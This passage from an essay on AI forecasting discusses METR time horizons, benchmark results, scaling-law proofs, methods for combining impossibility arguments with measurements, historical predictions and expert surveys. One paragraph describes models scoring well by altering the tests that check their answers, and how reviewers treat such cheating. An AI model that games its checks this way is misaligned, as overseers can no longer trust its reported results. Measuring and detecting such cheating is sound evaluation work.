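Naam puts the 80 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 4 hours, whereas METR put its 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more. In METR's formula, a fourfold gap corresponds to b = 1. If the gap stayed fourfold, the 80 per cent horizon would reach one working month two doublings after the 50 per cent horizon did, which would move the three dates in the table to August 2027, May 2028 and August 2029. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because that would require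 many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Models also sometimes get a high score without doing the task, for example by changing the tests that check their answers. METR searches the records of each run for signs of cheating, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. Suppose a model passes 6 of 10 long tasks but cheats on 2 of those 6. Its success rate is 60 per cent if the cheating runs count as successes, 40 per cent if they count as failures, and 50 per cent if the reviewers discard them. The model's horizon could therefore be longer than, shorter than or about equal to the length of these tasks, depending only on how the reviewers treat cheating.

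Changing the test can alter a trend even when the models stay the same. METR's January revision increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. Lower early values and higher recent ones make the line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

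ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly AI can catch up with people on a test with almost no earlier trend. The test is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, says that people can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent. In July Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that the model had scored 99.9 per cent and saturated the test.

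The foundation confirmed that figure in its report on Astra, but only with software that included OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context window. With the foundation's standard software for comparing models, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Whether Astra had reached the human level in September therefore depends on what counts as part of the system. The comparison also needs a clearer human baseline, because a group of people can together solve every puzzle even if no single member could solve them all.

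### Tests and jobs

METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do any eight-hour job. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people who set the times were new to the projects. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers, because someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner. It has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the overall quality of their work than when automatic tests score it.

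Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that, because of these differences and a small, biased sample of people, the graph provides almost no information about whether AI will replace workers. He also lists further differences that Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged, such as that the tasks involve no cooperation or competition with others and that few have severe consequences for mistakes. These are good reasons not to apply the horizons directly to whole occupations. But Witkin goes too far, since a large rise on a fixed set of software tasks is evidence of some improvement at software work, even if the size of that improvement in practice is unclear.

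Companies have begun to publish measurements from real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, the success rate of its agents on research tasks changed as follows:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could manage at a 23 per cent success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. But a success rate of 46 per cent on tasks of 2 to 4 hours suggests that the task length at which they would succeed half the time was no more than a few hours. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 per cent on tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 25 per cent on those that involved writing code to run finished models.

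Naam uses such data to argue that the best-known forecasts are far too optimistic. He estimates that the 80 per cent horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, adjusted for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He also says OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those projections implied.

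Part of the gap may come from the human baseline. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in a particular field could be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If company staff estimated their tasks by an expert's speed, a gap of only three or four times would remain. His evidence about the growth rate would matter more for a forecast, because a widening gap delays a crossing by more and more, rather than by the fixed number of doublings that a constant gap would add. But that evidence covers only four months at one company, and OpenAI's figures at lower success rates grew quickly.

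METR's November update included tasks with no answer that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article's explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. A forecast about choosing research directions would need a separate trend for such tasks, and there are not yet enough results to fit one.

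### Proofs that predict a trend

Some theorists try to explain the shape of scaling trends by deriving how fast errors should fall from assumptions about the data. Their work can support an extrapolation wherever those assumptions hold.

Sharma and Kaplan, in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), assume that the data lie on a surface with d dimensions, as points on a map lie on a surface with two. A network with N weights can divide this surface into roughly N patches, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If the network uses a linear approximation to a smooth function on each patch, its error is proportional to the width squared, so its squared error falls as N^(−4/d). Doubling the network's size halves the squared error when d = 4, but when d = 20 the network must be 32 times as large to halve it.

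Hutter, in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), gives a simpler model that allows an exact proof. A learner memorises the answer to every question it sees and gets all others wrong. The i-th most common question comes up with probability p_i, proportional to 1/i^(1+a), where a is a positive number. A few questions are therefore very common, and an endless number are rare. After n examples, the expected error is the sum over all questions of

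p_i(1 − p_i)^n,

because a question causes an error only if it comes up now and did not come up in any of the n examples. The learner has probably seen the questions with p_i well above 1/n and missed those well below it. The dividing line is at about i = n^(1/(1+a)). The total probability of all the questions beyond any point i is proportional to i^(−a), so the error falls in proportion to

n^(−a/(1+a)).

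If a is 1, the error falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. If a is 0.25, halving it takes 32 times as many.

Suppose a is 1, the learner gets 20 per cent of questions wrong, and a measured group of people gets 5 per cent wrong. To match them, the learner must halve its error twice, which takes 16 times as many examples. The factor of 16 follows from the theorem, but the forecaster also needs measurements of both error rates and must assume that a real system learns like this memoriser and that enough new examples exist.

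The learner's error also depends on the distribution of questions. If there were only 1,000 possible questions, the learner would eventually see them all, and its error would fall much faster than any power law. If people began to ask different questions, the error could rise.

Researchers can check such assumptions. Zipf's law is a power law in which the second most common item is about half as common as the first, the third about a third as common, and so on. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that the positions AlphaZero meets in board games roughly follow a law of this kind, and that its agents reduce their errors on common positions first, as a related theory predicts. But in some games larger agents played worse than smaller ones. In those games, positions from the end of the game were among the most common, which gave the frequency distribution an unusual shape.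 The larger agents seemed to concentrate on these less important positions and got worse at the early ones that decided the game.

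## How to weigh theorems and measurements in a forecast

A forecaster may have both an argument that machines will never do something and measurements suggesting that they soon will. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for combining the two, although they wrote it with the safety of particle accelerators in mind. One influential analysis had put the chance that an accelerator would produce a planet-destroying particle at less than two in a billion a year. They pointed out that this is the probability of disaster if the analysis is sound, and that the analysis might contain a mistake. If X is the event and A means "the argument is sound", the overall probability is

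P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the bar means "given".

If the argument concludes that X is impossible, P(X | A) is 0 and the first term disappears. Suppose X is that a machine will match a stated group of translators by 2035. A forecaster thinks that an impossibility argument is 5 per cent likely to be sound, and would otherwise give X a 60 per cent chance. Then

P(X) = 0 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57.

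The argument lowers the forecast by three percentage points. The forecast would fall to 30 per cent if the argument were 50 per cent likely to be sound, and to 6 per cent if it were 90 per cent likely.

A mistake in an impossibility argument is no reason to expect X, so the figure of 60 per cent has to come from other evidence. Someone who finds the gap in Lucas's argument should return to 60 per cent rather than raise the forecast to 100.

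Several weak arguments can add up. If three independent arguments each have a 5 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, and the forecast falls to 51 per cent. But the arguments in this dispute are often not independent. Lucas and Penrose both rely on the reliability of human mathematical reasoning, so an objection to one argument often weakens the other.

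New results should also change the forecaster's confidence in the argument. Suppose it starts at 50 per cent, and a machine then gets a test score that had a 5 per cent chance of occurring if the argument was sound and a 50 per cent chance if it was not. The argument's new probability is

(0.5 × 0.05)/(0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.09.

### Errors in proofs and in bridge principles

An argument from a theorem to a forecast is sound only if the theorem and the bridge principle are both true. The probability that it is sound is therefore the probability that the theorem is true times the probability that the bridge principle is true given the theorem. The table shows how each probability affects the translation forecast.

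| Theorem true | Bridge principle true | Argument sound | Forecast for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5% | 4.9% | 57.1% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 57.0% |
| 98% | 50% | 49% | 30.6% |

Removing all doubt about the theorem barely changes the forecast, while better evidence for the bridge principle nearly halves it.

Ord and colleagues make a similar distinction between an argument's calculations and the theories and models behind them. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, but nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed either mistake.

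Proofs do contain errors, though. Gwern collects examples in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* and distinguishes faulty proofs of true theorems from proofs of false claims. The first kind seems to be much more common. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most new results were true but that perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's collected papers, and only one paper was beyond repair. If mathematicians can repair a faulty proof, the error does little damage to a forecast, because the forecast depends on whether the theorem is true.

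Gwern acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal, and the error rates he quotes are guesses that range from one flawed paper in 333 to Boas's one proof in two. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, in *Reasons to be concerned*, asks people who say that errors are rare how they know, since nobody checks most proofs carefully. His list of errors includes a 2004 proof about an encryption method that became an international standard. In 2018 two researchers published practical attacks on the method. Checking proofs by computer helps, but The Shape of Code, a blog about software engineering, mentions one proof-checking program with 83 reports of bugs that let it prove a falsehood.

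These problems matter most for new theorems that few people have studied. Generations of logicians have checked the theorems of Gödel and Turing, so almost all the doubt about arguments that use them is about the bridge principles, as it is for the version of the Ingenia theorem that Guerzhoy accepts. A bridge principle can also be nearly certain, as when an observer watches someone sort cards by comparing pairs.

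### The brain as an example

Human brains are physical systems, so they are a counterexample to any claim that no physical system can have human-level abilities. Anyone who accepts this should give an argument that relies on that claim a near-zero probability of being sound.

The example of the brain is weaker against other premises. It does not show that a digital computer could do the same work, because that would also require everything the brain does to be computable. Penrose accepts that brains are physical but denies that everything they do is computable. We also cannot use the brain to predict when computers will match people, since engineers might need centuries to find a working design.

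The brain's evolutionary history gives some reason to doubt that progress will stop at the human level. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, points out that the width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited supply of energy all restricted the brain's size, and that evolution did not select it for skill at algebraic number theory. He therefore sees no reason to think that people are close to the limit of what is physically possible.

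### Earlier forecasts and how they turned out

In a 1957 talk, printed in 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the following ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces. They predicted that a computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or, in the wording Gigerenzer and Goldstein give, of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

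The chess prediction came true about 30 years late, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The predictions about mathematics and music are harder to judge. According to *Can mathematics be done by machine?*, lecture slides by the mathematician Michael Harris, people still disagreed in 2001 about whether computers had met these goals. AI systems have since solved two of Erdős's open problems, but mathematicians could argue about whether those results are important. The mathematician Richard Bellman raised a similar objection in 1958, when he called it irresponsible to say that machines "think", "learn" and "create" without carefully defining those words.

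In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again. This assessment is easier to defend if he meant what computers would eventually do than if he meant when they would do it.

A bet on chess had clearer terms. In *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), the Scottish chess champion David Levy recalls playing the AI researcher John McCarthy at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. Levy won the game, and McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500 against this, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* records that Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7, though the program won one game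 of the match, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

In 1973 Levy wrote that he would still win if the bet were extended by ten years, to 1988. That was a good estimate. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, in 1989 two programs defeated well-known grandmasters, who rank above Levy's title of International Master. The same page mentions that a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, which happened 13 years later.

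These cases suggest that people who expected chess programs to improve were right about the outcome but often far too early about the date. Levy's scepticism about a particular deadline did much better than doubts that the outcome would ever happen. But famous predictions are a poor sample for judging how often forecasters are right, because people remember the most striking ones. Coulom's estimate for Go was too late rather than too early, so a forecaster should not simply add 30 years to every date.

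### Surveys and expert panels

Surveys help most when researchers repeat the same question. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, gives the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance of this: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey.

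When AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 2042. When it asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. These dates should be close, since a machine that did every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The 56-year gap is almost three times as large as the change in the first answer over eight years of AI progress.

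The survey's latest results came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. Only about 10 per cent of the 19,874 people invited replied, and the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies. It is reasonable evidence of what published researchers thought at the end of 2024, but 2042 is not a measurement of when machines will reach this level.

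The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence strictly, as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If this happened, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

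The experts' estimate of 2050 applies only if the event happens before 2100. Their answers therefore imply a chance of about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, by 2050, and about 60 per cent by 2065, their 75 per cent point. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

A forecast about what a panel will say also differs from a forecast about the world. A panelist might be certain that AI progress will be slow and still expect 20 per cent of colleagues to call it rapid, so that 20 per cent is not the chance that progress will be rapid. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising its report after the blogger titotal and others pointed out a mistake of this kind.

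The panel has tended to underestimate progress on tests. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of difficult programming problems would reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 needed to solve just five. Still, the institute had found the same tendency on three earlier tests, which is a reason to expect test scores to be reached earlier than the panel predicts. It is a weaker reason to adjust the panel's dates for whole occupations, because nobody yet knows how accurate those are.

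Definitions also matter when people say that something is impossible. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers about systems that match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent thought such systems already existed and 3.9 per cent, or four people, thought nobody could build them. The second figure is close to the 5 per cent in the worked example, but a poll this small can't replace examining an argument's premises.

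Even full-time forecasters can change their minds quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had changed little and that they felt somewhat more confident. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They defined this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so anyone relying on the 2027 date should consider how much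 it depends on that estimate.

### Direct trials against people

When a machine and people have done the same task under the same conditions, a forecaster can use the result instead of an argument about whether the machine can match them. But the result applies only to those people and conditions, and testing different people could change the answer.

In forecasting competitions, researchers often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 57 per cent scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.32 if it does not. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on one set of questions, better than the median member of the public but worse than the superforecasters' 0.081.

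The same article reports that an AI system based on a Claude model came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in a spring 2026 tournament, and also 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions. It ranked far above the typical entrant but slightly below the middle of those 54. A forecast that AI will match "human forecasters" could therefore already be true or still be false, depending on which group the term refers to.

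### Pinker and Aaronson on scaling

In 2022 Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker debated whether making language models such as GPT-3 larger would eventually lead to machines that could do all human intellectual work. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker argued that "general intelligence" was not a coherent goal. He described intelligence as the use of information to reach a goal in an environment, so there were as many kinds of intelligence as goals and environments. He expected "better and better gadgets" but no superintelligence.

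Aaronson answered with a thought experiment. If the mind is a computation, a computer could in principle simulate Albert Einstein's brain and run it a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity within hours. Aaronson argued that people would recognise such a system as superintelligent, so whether anyone could build one was an engineering question. He did not expect anyone to build AI this way.

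Pinker replied that a thousandfold increase in speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for finding good theories even before being sped up. Pinker also objected that thinking a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster, because scientists have to wait for experiments, and that objection is harder to answer.

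On the practical question, Pinker doubted that each larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before, and said nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate them. Aaronson said nobody knew the answer, but he expected to know much more by 2030. One thing he listed to watch for was whether language models would produce original mathematical proofs.

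People now use language models for all the kinds of writing Pinker mentioned, and AI systems have produced new proofs. These developments count against his expectations about what the models would be useful for. It is less clear that they settle the argument about scaling, because developers also added reinforcement learning, tools and long chains of reasoning. Pinker separately claimed that GPT-3 was a poor model of the human mind, noting that it had trained on the equivalent of about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children learn to talk well in about three. Later models' success at useful work does not refute that claim, because a model can do a task as well as people do without resembling the human mind.

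### Why a trend does not need a guarantee

Sceptics are right that a trend can stop, since it carries no guarantee, unlike a theorem. Pinker mentioned the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s, which were physically possible but which nobody ever sold. Aaronson drew a comparison with the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people dismissed the growth in cases in February 2020 because the implications seemed absurd, and were alarmed by March. But he acknowledged that dismissing such warnings is often correct, as it was for outbreaks that died out.

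The possibility that a trend will stop is a reason to give a forecast based on it a probability below 100 per cent. Suppose computers will match a certain group of people in three years if a trend continues, and a forecaster thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of stopping each year. The chance that it lasts three years is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. A sceptic who puts the yearly chance of stopping at 50 per cent gets 12.5 per cent. The two can then argue about the yearly figure, using evidence such as how long similar trends have lasted. Both should add some probability that machines reach the human level by another route after the trend stops.

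The prediction that a trend will stop isn't guaranteed either. Someone who demands a theorem from only one side assumes the other side is right until proven wrong. Van Rooij and colleagues come close to doing this when they ask for proof that human-like AI is inevitable.

A sceptic might also object that such probabilities are invented. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection by comparing AI with *Challenger*. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When doing nothing is also a choice, people have to use rough and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement. Weak evidence is then a reason to report a wide range and revise it often.

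Measurements need bridge principles too. Lifland and colleagues listed two weaknesses in their own use of time horizons to predict when AI will automate programming. The first was that they did not know what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. The second was that people strongly disagreed about whether growth in horizons would speed up as developers used more computing power, and this disagreement could lead to vastly different predictions. A good fit to past data does not remove either weakness.

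### A forecast worked through

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted when an AI model would achieve 80 per cent success on software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. In spring 2026 the median superforecaster gave an even chance of this happening by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

The first step in applying the method to the 2028 forecast is to consider the theorems. Undecidability and worst-case hardness concern whole classes of problems, whereas the forecast covers a limited set of tasks that people can finish. For any task with a known solution, a program that printed it would pass, so no theorem can show that every program must fail. The results about transformers cover a single pass, but the models can write out intermediate steps and use tools. A forecaster might therefore leave a 1 per cent chance that some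 impossibility argument applies after all.

The baseline is METR's set of human working times, which are uncertain for long tasks. On 8 May 2026 METR put the 80 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, while Naam's figure was 4 hours. Starting from METR's figure, reaching 8 hours takes about 1.37 more doublings (log₂(8/3.1)). If the 80 per cent horizon grows at the rates in METR's January table, it will reach 8 hours between September 2026 and February 2027.

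If the human times were wrong by a factor of 2.3 in the unfavourable direction, the measured horizon would have to reach 18.4 hours. At the slowest of the three rates, that would happen in September 2027, still within the deadline.

The event may already have happened. GPT-6 Astra's 50 per cent horizon is reportedly about 40 hours. If its 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of that, as Naam's figure for Mythos suggests, Astra can complete 10-hour tasks about 80 per cent of the time. A forecaster who allows for mistakes in these figures, changes to the test and a deliberate slowdown might put the probability at 95 per cent if no impossibility argument applies. With a 99 per cent chance that none applies, the overall forecast is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 per cent.

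If METR confirms that Astra's 80 per cent horizon exceeds eight hours, that would settle the question. A figure below four hours would mean little or no progress since Mythos, so the forecaster should lower the estimate substantially.

The estimate also changes if the forecast is about real work. On OpenAI's own research tasks of 4 to 8 hours, its agents' success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent between March and October 2026, which is about a 3.6-fold rise in the odds of success, from 0.15 to 0.54. Reaching an 80 per cent success rate, or odds of 4, would require a further 7.4-fold rise. At the same pace, this would take 11 months, until September 2027.

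That date rests on two measurements from one company, and Naam thinks progress at high success rates has been slower. A forecaster might therefore give only a 70 per cent chance that agents will reach 80 per cent on these tasks by the end of 2028. Allowing a 1 per cent chance that an impossibility argument is right lowers this to about 69 per cent. Changing the tasks has lowered the forecast by 25 points, and the impossibility argument has lowered it by less than one.
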